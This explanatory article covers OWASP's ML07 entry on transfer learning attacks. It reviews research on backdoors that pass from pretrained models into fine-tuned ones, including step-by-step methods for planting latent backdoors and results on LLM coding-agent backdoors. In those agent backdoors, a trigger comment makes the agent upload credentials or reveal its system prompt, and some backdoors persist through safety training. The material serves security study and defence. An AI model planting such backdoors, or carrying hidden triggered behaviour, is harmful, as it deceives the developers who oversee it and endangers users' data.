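# The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 Entry on Transfer Learning Attacks (ML07)

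## What does the ML07 entry say?

ML07:2023, "Transfer Learning Attack", is the seventh entry in the Machine Learning Security Top 10, a draft list of security risks to machine-learning systems. The list is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that produces free security guidance and tools. Transfer learning means building a model for a new task by starting from one already trained on another task. The entry, which fills less than two pages, is usually read as a warning that somebody may have hidden harmful behaviour in the first model, and that this behaviour can pass into models built from it. That reading is sensible, though the entry does not use that wording.

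### Transfer learning and backdoors

A firm might want its office doors to open when a camera recognises an employee. A face-recognition model is typically a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. Adjustable values called weights determine how the layers do this, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right answers. Training such a network from scratch takes a very large collection of photographs and a lot of computing. If the firm has perhaps twenty pictures of each employee, it can instead download a public model that somebody else trained to tell thousands of strangers apart, and adapt it.

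The public model is called the pretrained model, or teacher, and the model the firm builds from it is called the downstream model, or student. *Poster* (2018), a short conference paper on the risks of transferring knowledge between models, describes a common procedure for a teacher with N layers. The builder copies the first N − 1 layers into the student, adds a new final layer to do the classifying, and trains the result on the new task. The final layer is replaced because the teacher's has one output for each stranger, and the firm needs one for each employee. The copied layers are useful because they already reduce a photograph to features that distinguish faces, and those features work about as well for employees as for strangers.

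Fine-tuning is further training of some or all of a pretrained model's weights on new data. A layer is frozen if the firm leaves its copied weights unchanged during this step. The firm can freeze everything except the new final layer, which takes little computing and works with few photographs. It can also train the last few copied layers, or it can freeze nothing, which is called full fine-tuning. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian, 2023) attributes the popularity of transfer learning to the data and computing saved by reusing weights. It also warns that an adversary can exploit the dependence of many downstream models on one released model.

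A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or some other feature that the attacker has chosen. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, or tampering with training data in order to change what a model learns. Suppose the attacker slips into the teacher's training set photographs of many different people in bright green glasses, all labelled as the same person. The finished model recognises everybody correctly until somebody puts on green glasses, and then it reports that one person. Two measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs without the glasses. The attack success rate is the share of photographs with the glasses on which the model does what the attacker wants, so if 97 wearers out of 100 come out as the chosen person, the rate is 97%. An attacker wants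 both numbers high, because a model with poor clean accuracy would find no users. (To pass for one of the firm's own employees, whom the teacher has never seen, the attacker would need a latent backdoor, one planted for a class that the pretrained model does not yet recognise.)

Backdoors are hard to find. *Development-time threats*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange's guide to AI security, gives three reasons: a model has no code that a reviewer could search for the backdoor, people can't make sense of its parameters by looking at them, and testers typically try normal cases. Its example is a missile's camera system that an attacker has trained to mistake houses for fighter planes. A good test set may reveal the error if every house triggers it, but probably not if only houses with white crosses on the door do, because the set is unlikely to include any.

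### A list still in draft

Draft v0.3 of OWASP's list, which has a copyright notice running to 2023, names Shain Singh, Sagar Bhure and Rob van der Veer as lead authors. According to the project's repository page, Bhure and Singh contributed the initial version. The page also lists the project's status as "Incubator", OWASP's label for work at an early stage. The list is for developers, engineers who build and operate machine-learning systems, and application security specialists. Some of these readers will know a lot about securing web software but very little about neural networks.

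As of July 2026, OWASP's landing page for the list still carried a notice that the work is a draft under frequent modification, and its paragraphs on aim, audience and scope matched v0.3 word for word. The entries have changed more than the landing page. When Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) covered the list in August 2023, ML06 was titled "Corrupted Packages" and ML10 "Neural Net Reprogramming". In v0.3 they are "AI Supply Chain Attacks" and "Model Poisoning", and ML06 has since changed again, with a new title, "ML Supply Chain Attacks", and new text. ML07 has kept its title, though its text may have changed since v0.3.

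Other frameworks cite the list, mostly as a cross-reference. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, a reference page in the AI governance framework of a foundation for open-source software in finance, picks out ML07 and three of the other nine entries (ML02, ML06 and ML09). OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* includes the list among its overviews of AI security threats. The list is not one of OWASP's two flagship AI projects, which OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* names as the Exchange and the GenAI Security Project. The same page describes top 10 lists as "more for awareness" than for comprehensive guidance. That judgement comes from a project that Van der Veer, one of the list's lead authors, founded in 2022 and leads.

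### The text, part by part

ML07 opens with a definition of one sentence. In a transfer learning attack, as OWASP has it, the attacker first trains a model for one task and "then fine-tunes it on another task", with the aim of making it misbehave. Five preventions follow:

- regular monitoring and updating of the training datasets;
- secure and trusted training datasets;
- model isolation, for example by separating the training environment from the deployment environment;
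- differential privacy, a family of techniques that add noise so that no single training record has much influence on the result;
- regular security audits.

The entry gives one scenario. An attacker trains a model on a malicious dataset of manipulated face images to target a face-recognition system that a security firm uses to verify identities. The attacker "transfers the model's knowledge" to that system, which then starts using the manipulated model and making mistakes. For instance, the attacker might present a doctored image of themselves and pass as a legitimate user. The scenario doesn't explain how the transfer happens, whether the firm downloaded the model or the attacker broke in and installed it. It also doesn't mention the firm training the model further.

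The "References" section after the scenario is empty, as it is in all ten entries in v0.3. The omission matters more here than in some other entries. A reader puzzled by the definition of data poisoning can find dozens of papers under that name, but "transfer learning attack" is a much less settled term, and the entry cites no paper to help readers work out which attack it refers to here.

The longest part of ML07 is its risk table, which gives five scores.

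| Heading | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 5 (Easy) | None |
| ML application specific | 4 | The attack targets the machine-learning application and can do significant harm to the model and the organisation |
| ML operations specific | 3 | The attack takes knowledge of machine-learning operations but is relatively easy to carry out |
| Detectability | 1 (Difficult) | The compromised model's results may look correct |
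| Technical | 5 (Difficult) | The attack takes a high level of expertise and a willingness to tamper with training data or pretrained models |

The draft doesn't explain these numbers, and its glossary has letter headings but no entries, so their meaning has to be inferred from the labels and from comparison with the other nine entries. A higher exploitability score means an easier attack. A higher detectability score means an attack that is easier to notice, so 1 is the worst score for a defender. ML07 has the lowest detectability score in the list, which is consistent with how hard backdoors are to notice. The two "specific" scores seem to rate how closely the attack depends on the machine-learning application and on the way an organisation runs its models, but this is a guess.

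The "Technical" rating is in the "Impact" column, where one would expect a measure of damage, but the label "Difficult" and the reason given both describe the skill the attacker needs. ML07 therefore rates the same attack as easy to exploit and as requiring a high level of technical expertise. This seems more likely to result from a loosely defined template than from a deliberate distinction between planting a backdoor and using it. The entry does not draw that distinction, and ML01 (manipulated inputs) and ML08 (skewed feedback data) also pair "Easy" with "Difficult". The distinction would reconcile the ratings, because planting a working backdoor may take a specialist, whereas using it takes only a pair of green glasses, and every firm that adopts the tainted model is exposed without further work by the attacker.

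The rest of the table describes the attacker as someone who knows machine learning and has access to the training dataset or to pretrained models. The weaknesses include "insecure storage and sharing of pre-trained models". The impacts include misleading results, a breach of confidential training data, and reputational and legal trouble. Under this and every other table in the draft, OWASP cautions that the chart is only a sample based on the scenario, and that the actual risk depends on the circumstances of each system. The scores are therefore not a basis for ranking ML07 against the other entries in a real risk assessment.

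### Who does the fine-tuning?

Read literally, the definition describes one attacker who both trains and fine-tunes a single model. The firm with the office doors is involved only, perhaps, as the recipient of the finished model. At least one published summary, from Security Boulevard, follows this reading. It explains ML07 as an attacker retraining an existing model on a malicious dataset and getting the altered model into the application that the victim uses. In that account, the model is sound until the attacker retrains it.

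Most of the entry points to the opposite order. Three of the five preventions describe malicious knowledge passing from "the attacker's model to the target model", which implies two models, only one of which is the attacker's. The risk table lists access to pretrained models as one of the attacker's means and careless sharing of such models as one of the weaknesses. In the scenario, the attacker also trains first and the security firm ends up with the resulting model. However, the statement that the firm's system starts using the manipulated model could equally describe a swapped file that nobody fine-tuned.

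So "hidden behaviour that persists after fine-tuning" is an interpretation of ML07. The entry does not use the words "backdoor" or "trigger", or claim that the harm outlasts further training. This interpretation is still the most useful one, because it covers the case where the victim trains last. If the attacker trains last, the victim simply receives a corrupted or substituted model, which other entries in the list already cover. If the victim trains last, as when the firm trains its student on genuine photographs of its own staff, that training may or may not remove the backdoor. Anyone who builds on a stranger's model needs to know whether it does, and the question does not arise under any other entry in the list.

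"Transfer learning attack" has a third possible sense, in which no model is tampered with. *Poster* is about this kind of attack. The teacher model is public, so an attacker can study it and use what they learn to craft images that fool the student models built from it. This exploits transfer learning, but it does not fit ML07, because the attacker in ML07 always trains or alters something.

### Overlap with ML02, ML06 and ML10

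The green glasses example fits four OWASP categories, which shows how hard it is to separate ML07 from related entries. An attacker adds the mislabelled photographs to the training set of a public face-recognition model, the publisher releases the model, and the firm downloads it and fine-tunes it on its staff. By OWASP's definitions, this is data poisoning (ML02) because the attacker manipulated training data to make a model misbehave. It is also a supply-chain attack (ML06), a category that covers modifying or replacing a library or model that a system uses, along with the associated data. It is a transfer learning attack (ML07) because the firm reused the model for a new task. Model poisoning (ML10) involves manipulated parameters and would most naturally apply if the attacker had edited the weights directly. But in ML10's own scenario, an attacker can make a bank's cheque reader mistake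 a 5 for a 2 by altering images in the training dataset, so the green glasses example fits ML10 too.

A team that uses the list as a checklist will get different advice depending on where it files the incident. ML02 has advice about validating and guarding the team's own training data, though the team never had the poisoned photographs. ML06 has advice about package signatures and repositories. The sample detectability scores also differ: 5 ("Easy") in ML06, whose scenario involves a tampered code package, 3 in ML10, 2 in ML02 and 1 in ML07.

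Later editing has probably widened the overlap with ML06. OWASP's *ML06:2023 ML サプライチェーン攻撃 (ML Supply Chain Attacks)*, the newer text of ML06 in Koki Takeyama's unofficial Japanese translation of the list, names model hubs as one part of the supply chain that attackers target. People download pretrained models from these websites, and a tainted pretrained model seems to be exactly the case ML07 was written to cover.

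The OWASP AI Exchange has a tidier arrangement. It treats all of this as model poisoning in a broad sense and divides it by where the attacker intervenes: in the data, in the development environment (for instance, the stored parameters or the training code), or in a trained model supplied by a third party. It calls the last of these supply-chain model poisoning. The attacker manipulates a model with poisoned data or by changing its parameters, and the victim unknowingly obtains it and uses it or trains it further, while the unwanted behaviour remains. If the victim trains it further, according to the Exchange, "the attack is called a transfer learning attack".

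That sentence supplies what ML07 leaves out: the victim does the fine-tuning, the behaviour is still there afterwards, and a transfer learning attack is a special case of a supply-chain attack. It is the nearest thing to a clarification of ML07 that OWASP has published, though it is not official, even with van der Veer involved in both projects. The Exchange also concludes from the definition that protecting a model's parameters helps only while someone is manipulating them, which in a supply-chain attack happens before the victim obtains the model. The victim can still choose suppliers carefully and modify the finished model, for example by pruning it or fine-tuning it on clean data.

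## How can a backdoor pass from a pretrained model into models built on it?

Transfer learning interferes with an ordinary backdoor, which ties a trigger to one of the model's outputs. The green glasses make the teacher identify the wearer as one particular stranger, but that output disappears when the firm with the office doors replaces the final layer. The attacker also can't mislabel photographs as one of the firm's employees in advance, because the teacher has no such label. However, the copied layers may still respond to the glasses.

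### What an ordinary backdoor leaves behind

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested this with traffic signs in *BadNets*. They trained a model to sort US signs into three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and poisoned the training data so that a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the model pick a wrong class at random. The model correctly classified only 1.3% of the signs with the square. They then adapted it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes in their dataset, as a user unaware of the backdoor would. They kept the convolutional layers, which come earlier in the network and detect shapes and patches of colour, and retrained the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

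The Swedish model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the yellow square. A model built in the same way from a US model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The square therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the first model and 2.5 in the second. A user could not have detected the backdoor from accuracy on ordinary signs, which was slightly higher in the backdoored model. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the backdoored US model that fired only when the square was present, and the same neurons fired in the Swedish model.

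Multiplying the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the transfer reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 45.1%, and clean accuracy to 68.3%. The paper's headline figure, a 25% drop, seems to come from this strengthened version, because 45.1% is about 25 points below the honest model's accuracy on the same signs.

The backdoor still caused the Swedish model to make more mistakes when the square was present, but the attacker could not choose which mistakes. Such errors could be dangerous on a road, but they would be little use to an intruder at the firm's door, who has to be identified as somebody with access.

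### What the attacker controls

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) keep control of the answer with what they call a latent backdoor. The attacker controls the teacher, either by training and publishing it or by tampering with somebody else's copy. The attacker also has enough computing power to retrain the model and some images of the target, which is the class the attacker wants assigned to every input with the trigger. For the firm's doors, the target might be the head of security. Yao (2020) notes in a dissertation on the same work, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, that LinkedIn profiles and staff directories can supply such pictures. The student's label can have any name, as long as it stands for the same person.

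The attacker has no access to the student, its training data or its training run. The attacker therefore has to guess whether the firm will ever enrol the head of security, though such guesses are often safe (a model for US traffic signs will almost certainly include stop signs). The attacker also can't dictate how many layers the firm freezes, but can influence the choice. Publishers of teacher models usually recommend which layers to freeze, and at the time tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last one. The attacker publishes similar advice and counts on the firm to follow it.

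### How the attacker plants it

The attacker ties the trigger to internal features instead of a label. In a network's later layers, different photographs of one person produce similar lists of numbers. The attacker alters the teacher so that any image with the trigger produces roughly the same list as photographs of the head of security. The released model doesn't need a label for that person. The attacker makes this change in a layer that the firm will probably leave frozen, so that fine-tuning can't undo it. Yao and colleagues write Kₜ for the layer where the attacker matches the features and K for the number of layers that the student freezes. The attack requires Kₜ to be no larger than K.

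On the attacker's side there are five steps:

1. The attacker gives the teacher a temporary final layer that includes the target, and retrains it on a small set of images of the target and a larger set of comparable images of other people or things.
2. The attacker chooses the trigger's position and shape, then computes the colours that bring the features of images with the trigger as close as possible to the target's. In the experiments the trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image.
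3. The attacker adjusts the teacher's weights to make the match closer still.
4. The attacker puts the original final layer back, which removes the target from the model's outputs.
5. The attacker releases the teacher with advice to freeze at least the first Kₜ layers.

Yao's dissertation adds retraining to the fourth step. The restored final layer no longer fits the altered layers beneath it, so the attacker can retrain that layer to recover the teacher's normal accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, also describes this retraining as preferable.

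In the third step, the attacker trains the model to make the following quantity small:

J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(f(x′), φ)

The first term is the normal training loss. It compares the model's answer F(x) for an image x with the correct label y, and it is large when the answer is wrong. The second term, which ordinary training lacks, measures the distance D between f(x′) and φ. Here x′ is the same image with the trigger pasted on, f(x′) is the list of features it produces at layer Kₜ, and φ is the typical list for the target class. Yao and colleagues use the mean squared difference for D, which makes φ the average over the target's images. The number λ sets how much the match counts relative to accuracy. Without the first term, the model could achieve a perfect match by giving every image the same features, but it could then no longer tell one person from another.

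### Why the victim completes the backdoor

The released teacher contains only part of the backdoor. An image with the trigger produces the head of security's features, but the teacher has no output for that person. *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, the version of this work published at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2019, describes such backdoors as "incomplete".

The firm completes the backdoor when it enrols the head of security. Fine-tuning on genuine, correctly labelled photographs trains the new final layer to identify images with features close to φ as this person. An image with the trigger has nearly the same features, so this training also lets an intruder in.

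A small example with invented numbers shows why the later layers don't distinguish the two. Suppose layer Kₜ produces only two features, and the firm has trained a final layer on top of it to tell Alice, the head of security, from Bob, a colleague. For any photograph with features (a, b), Alice's score is 2a − b and Bob's is 2b − a, and the model picks the person with the higher score.

| Photograph | Features at layer Kₜ | Alice's score | Bob's score | Result |
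|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (4.0, 1.0) | 7.0 | −2.0 | Alice |
| Bob | (1.0, 4.0) | −2.0 | 7.0 | Bob |
| Bob with the trigger | (3.9, 1.1) | 6.7 | −1.7 | Alice |

Alice leads by 9.0 points on her own photograph and by 8.4 on Bob's with the trigger. The two photographs differ by 0.1 in each feature, and the final layer currently turns that difference into a 0.6-point change in her lead. To keep the first result and reverse the second, it would have to turn the same difference into a change of more than 9 points, so it would have to be over 15 times as sensitive in that direction. Nothing in the firm's training data would make it that sensitive, because none of the firm's photographs has the trigger. A layer that sensitive would also tend to reject Alice whenever a change of lighting moved her features by a similar amount. If the two photographs had exactly the same features, no later layer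 could separate them, because the same input always gives the same output.

The paper's Lemma 1 generalizes this argument. According to the lemma, if the student freezes at least the first Kₜ layers and the target is one of the student's classes, the latent backdoor will become a live one "with a high probability". The proof is one paragraph of prose arguing that the frozen layers still give similar features for the target and for images with the trigger, and that this similarity carries through to the final answer no matter how the remaining layers change.

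That is a good explanation, but as a proof it has gaps. It sets no limit on how far apart the features may be, or on how much the later layers may magnify the difference. "However the remaining layers change" is therefore too strong when the features are only nearly equal. In the example, a sufficiently sensitive layer could separate Alice from Bob with the trigger, although normal training is unlikely to produce one. According to the proof, the attack also succeeds with the same probability as the student classifies correctly, but the paper's results don't match this. On irises, the student's accuracy was 90.8% and the attack worked every time. On handwritten digits, when the attacker had only one image of the target, accuracy was 97.5% and the attack worked 46.6% of the time, probably because the features matched poorly, whereas the lemma assumes a good match.

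*BadEncoder* (2021) describes a later attack that supports the underlying idea. It plants a backdoor in an image encoder, a pretrained network that outputs features for others to build classifiers on. The encoder gives images with the trigger similar features to a reference image of the attacker's choice. In one test, the downstream classifier assigned 99.73% of images with the trigger to the target class, compared with 10.38% with a clean encoder. When the researchers left out the part of the training that preserves the encoder's usefulness, the success rate fell substantially because the downstream classifier mislabeled the reference image. The attack therefore also depends on the classifier labeling the reference image correctly. If the firm's student model mistook Alice for Carol, it would probably identify an intruder with the trigger as Carol too.

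By the same logic, if images with the trigger share their features, the teacher should tend to give them all the same celebrity's name, and a tester who happened to have the trigger might notice. This casts doubt on Yao and colleagues' claim that no testing of the teacher can reveal a latent backdoor. Yao's dissertation makes the more careful claim that testing with normal inputs can't detect it. The practical difference is small, since testers would rarely have the trigger.

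### How well it worked

Yao and colleagues tried the attack on four tasks. In three of them, the teacher and student did similar work. For example, one teacher recognised German traffic signs and its student recognised US ones. In the fourth, the teacher recognised faces and the student identified people by their irises. The attacker's images of the target came from the same collection as the student's training data, but the student never trained on those images. The researchers measured success by adding the trigger to images from the attacker's own sources, and they report matching results with images from the student's test set.

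| Task (teacher → student) | Layers frozen | Images of the target | Attack success rate | Attack success rate with one image | Student's clean accuracy (from a clean teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 → digits 5–9 | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% (96.0%) |
| German → US traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% (84.7%) |
| Faces → 65 other people's faces | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4%) |
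| Faces → 520 people's irises | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4%) |

The attack needed little data. Three photographs of an iris were enough for a 100% success rate, and a single photograph of a face gave 92.4% on average over 20 runs. The attacker also needs images of things other than the target, but not many. On faces, four images of each other person were enough for 100%, and images of only two other people still gave 83.6%. The computed trigger mattered far more than the amount of data. With random patterns instead, the success rate on traffic signs stayed below 20%.

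They had less freedom in choosing the layer. The earliest layer at which the attack worked well was, depending on the task, either the last convolutional layer or the first of the fully connected layers that follow it. At layers before that, the success rate dropped sharply. Yao and colleagues put this down to the very large number of features in early layers, which often kept the optimisation from converging, and thought that an attacker with more data and computing might get further. The target layer therefore sat fairly close to the output, within reach of a student who fine-tuned a few more layers than the attacker recommended. In the paper's own test of that defence on faces, the success rate fell to 0% once fine-tuning reached layers before Kₜ. (Later attacks do without frozen layers.)

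The last column of the table only partly supports the paper's claims about accuracy. Yao and colleagues say that students built from infected teachers have accuracy "comparable" to those built from clean ones, and that the attack does not compromise accuracy. This is fair for digits, traffic signs and irises, where the infected version did slightly better. But on faces, the setting in which the paper introduces the attack, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, so the student's error rate more than tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. Yao and colleagues' slides for the conference talk make the claim directly above a table that marks this 5.6-point fall. A separate comparison in the paper gives the clean baseline as 97.7% for what appears to be the same set-up, which makes the gap slightly wider. The firm might not notice the loss, since it would have to build a second student from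 a clean teacher to compare.

Three further tests took the target images from a different source than the student's training data, as a real attacker might have to:

- For US stop signs, the researchers took photographs in the street with smartphones. The success rate was 100% with all of them and 67.1% with one.
- For iris recognition, they cropped the eyes out of five headshots of the target found on Google. The student learned from 160 smartphone photographs of eight volunteers, and the success rate was 90.8%, or 77.1% with one headshot.
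- For politicians, they collected ten low-resolution headshots of each target from Google, while the student learned from YouTube videos of members of Congress. The success rate was 99.8%, or 90.0% with one headshot.

The paper also uses the politicians to test several backdoors at once. In its scenario, an attacker who can't predict the next US president plants a latent backdoor for each likely candidate and waits for the White House to enrol the winner. The success rate stayed near 100% for up to three targets, then fell to 60% with nine, because more targets require more triggers, which makes the optimisation harder. The student's clean accuracy barely changed.

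The tests used a realistic source for the attacker's pictures but a less realistic trigger. The paper describes a sticker on a road sign, but in the experiments the researchers added the square to the image file. Yao's dissertation calls this assumption unrealistic, since somebody standing in front of a door camera can't edit what it records. Its next chapter tests physical objects as triggers for face recognition, using ordinary backdoors rather than latent ones. Sunglasses and headbands worked consistently and earrings did not, apparently because the models relied mostly on the face itself. This gives some reason to think an intruder could use glasses as a trigger, but it doesn't show that a latent backdoor would respond to them.

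The figures for the latent backdoor come from the May 2019 preprint. The conference slides and the dissertation a year later give the same success rates, so the results seem not to have changed before publication. The experiments used small image classifiers, the largest of which had 16 layers. They show that a backdoor can pass through transfer learning with its target intact if the student includes the target and leaves the right layers frozen, but not how often either condition holds in practice or how a much larger model would behave.

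## Do backdoors survive full fine-tuning, and are they found in public models?

Yao and colleagues' test on faces showed that the latent backdoor depends on frozen layers. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on a 50-layer image classifier with no layers frozen, and it succeeded on 2.26% of images. A model with no backdoor would score about the same, because roughly one test image in 45 showed the target class. If every backdoor behaved like this, the firm with the office doors could protect itself by fine-tuning every layer.

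Developers who adapt language models often train far more than a final layer. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor. Cursor started from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, and put it through three kinds of training: continued pretraining, a short phase of supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good output), and large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). A backdoor in a starting model would have to survive all three.

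Researchers have studied this problem in language models since at least 2020, when Kurita, Michel and Neubig published *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*. Weight poisoning means tampering with a model's weights before release so that a backdoor still works after someone else fine-tunes the model. The paper's triggers were rare words. A user's training data will hardly ever contain these words, so fine-tuning includes few or no examples that contradict the backdoor.

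### Why clean training can weaken a backdoor or strengthen it

Even without such examples, fine-tuning can damage a backdoor, because the backdoor and the user's task depend on the same weights. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect with two losses. The benign loss measures the model's errors on the user's data. The backdoor loss is large when the model is unlikely to produce the attacker's output on seeing the trigger, so a low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. Each loss has a gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves the weights against the benign gradient, and the backdoor loss changes as a side effect:

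change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (G_bd · G_cl)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the benign loss. The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats the loss as a straight line over one short step.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, the backdoor gradient is (2, 1), and the backdoor loss starts at 1.0. With the loss that Zhan and colleagues use, a value of 1.0 means a 37% chance of the attacker's output. The invented numbers below show what one step does for three benign gradients.

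| Benign gradient | Inner product | Change in backdoor loss | New backdoor loss | Chance of the attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 50% |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 37% |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | +0.3 | 1.3 | 27% |

The user's training on clean data strengthens the backdoor in the first row and weakens it in the last.

A backdoor also tends to last longer if its loss is lower when fine-tuning starts. If every step raised the loss by 0.3, a backdoor that started at 0.6 (a 55% chance of working) would fall below 50% after one step, while one that started at 0.01 (99%) would take three. The advantage of a strong backdoor is probably larger than this, because a loss close to zero tends to have a small gradient, which also makes the inner product small.

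To test this, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model that differed in initial strength but had similar gradient compatibility, their measure of how closely the two gradients align. After supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 23% of the time in the weakest variants and up to 95% in the strongest. When they varied compatibility instead, success generally rose with it, though not steadily. These tests separate the two factors only approximately, and they used an earlier data split in which the attacker and the developer shared some examples. The formula also covers only a single step from the released weights, so it can't predict the outcome of a whole training run, where gradients change over thousands of steps. Zhan and colleagues don't apply it to reinforcement learning.

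### How much survives

The same paper's main experiment concerns coding agents, models that edit and run software for a user. The attacker supplies a model that tries to upload a file of credentials when it encounters a certain comment in the code. The attacker knows what kind of work the agent will do but has none of the developer's training data. The unsuspecting developer then applies 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

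An ordinary backdoor worked in 100% of tests at release. The researchers also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened to withstand the developer's training.

| Model | Ordinary, after supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after supervised fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
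| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning did nearly all the damage. The changes during reinforcement learning were only one or two cases out of 100, which could easily be chance. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, two of the rates rose more during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, but Zhan and colleagues leave open whether this would happen again. No rate clearly fell during reinforcement learning. Similarly, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors for writing insecure code stayed active through safety training with reinforcement learning.

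An attack with a 7% success rate can still do harm if the attacker can put the trigger in many files, because each file is another attempt. If the attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about half the time.

More training weakened the ordinary backdoor in the 7B model, but the effect varied with the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples lowered its success rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 on fresh examples then lowered it to 2%. The comparison isn't clean enough to conclude that developers should use fresh data, because the fresh examples were failed attempts at the tasks, whereas the originals were successful ones. The matching run on the original examples also stopped after 800 updates, with the success rate at 16%.

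The 30B results have another weakness. The clean model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark and the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%, so a developer who compared the two scores would have seen that something was wrong. The same comparison would not have helped with the two smaller models, because their clean versions solved none of the tasks.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report much higher persistence in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted a backdoor called P-Trojan in three language models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using the task of labelling text as positive or negative. The trigger made the model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, and after that on programming and mathematics. P-Trojan kept 99–100% of its original success rate. After the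 first round alone, the success rate of an ordinary rare-word trigger fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 46% to 0% in another and from 87% to 4% in the third.

P-Trojan's success depended partly on replay, which the researchers used during the second round. Replay is the common practice of mixing in clean examples of the original task so that a model doesn't forget what it has learned. Without replay, P-Trojan's success on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell from 88% to 81%. The attack ties the backdoor to the original task, so preserving performance on that task tends to preserve the backdoor too.

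Cui and colleagues also explain persistence by the agreement between gradients, but one of their measurements is a reason not to rely on the sign alone. The ordinary trigger that fell from 100% to 70% had a gradient similarity of 0.20, which is low but positive, so on the first-order account the backdoor should have grown stronger. However, they measured gradients with respect to the final layer's outputs instead of the weights, so the two accounts are not directly comparable.

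Fine-tuning on an unrelated task weakened another backdoor but did not remove it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger. When an input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the developer's instructions that users don't normally see. Before further training, the attack worked every time on inputs slightly over the threshold. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, it worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for one built from a clean model, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. The unusual trigger may explain part of the drop in the attack's success, because ordinary training data can contain long inputs with normal answers, which directly contradict this backdoor.

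Some users distill a model instead of copying its weights. They train a new student model to imitate the teacher's answers, and if they use clean data, the trigger may never appear in training. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that four ordinary backdoors with success rates of 96–100% in the teacher fell below 1% in the student. Their own attack, which relies on patterns that already occur in ordinary images, kept a success rate of 95–99%. But when they removed the target class from the distillation data, its success rate was 0%, a limit it shares with the latent backdoor.

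### Backdoors that start working after fine-tuning

Zhan, Cui, Wen and their colleagues planted backdoors that already work when the model is released, so the question is how much of their effect remains after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues built a backdoor that does almost nothing at release and becomes active when the victim fine-tunes the model. Unlike the latent backdoor, it doesn't need frozen layers.

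In one experiment, the victim took an image model trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned all of it on aerial photographs of 45 kinds of place. The attacker wanted the model to label images with the trigger "parking lot". The attack's success rate rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87% afterwards, while accuracy on images without the trigger reached 93%. In a single run on a different task, in which the victim trained only about 2.5% of the model's parameters, the attack's success rate was still 55%.

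A tester who somehow had the exact trigger could expose a persistent backdoor in a downloaded model before anyone built on it, but would find almost no sign of a dormant one. The firm with the office doors would therefore have to test its finished student, and test it again after any later round of training. In one trial, Jin and colleagues reduced the backdoor's success rate in a fine-tuned model to 20% by removing neurons, but it rose again to 48% when they fine-tuned the model on more clean data. Two general-purpose detectors flagged none of the models with the dormant backdoor, although a specialised one caught it in all five models of the type it was designed for.

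The attacker still has to guess the victim's task fairly well. The attack changed 87% of the eligible answers to "parking lot" when the attacker prepared for one collection of aerial photographs and the victim used another. It changed 0.04% when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though the labels were the same ten digits.

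Those last two figures use a stricter measure than the usual attack success rate, counting only images that belong to another class and that the model didn't already assign to the target. The two measures can differ greatly when there are few classes. On a medical task with two classes, the 2019 latent backdoor scored 57% by the usual measure and 1.9% by the stricter one, so nearly all its apparent success came from images that the model would have put in the target class anyway.

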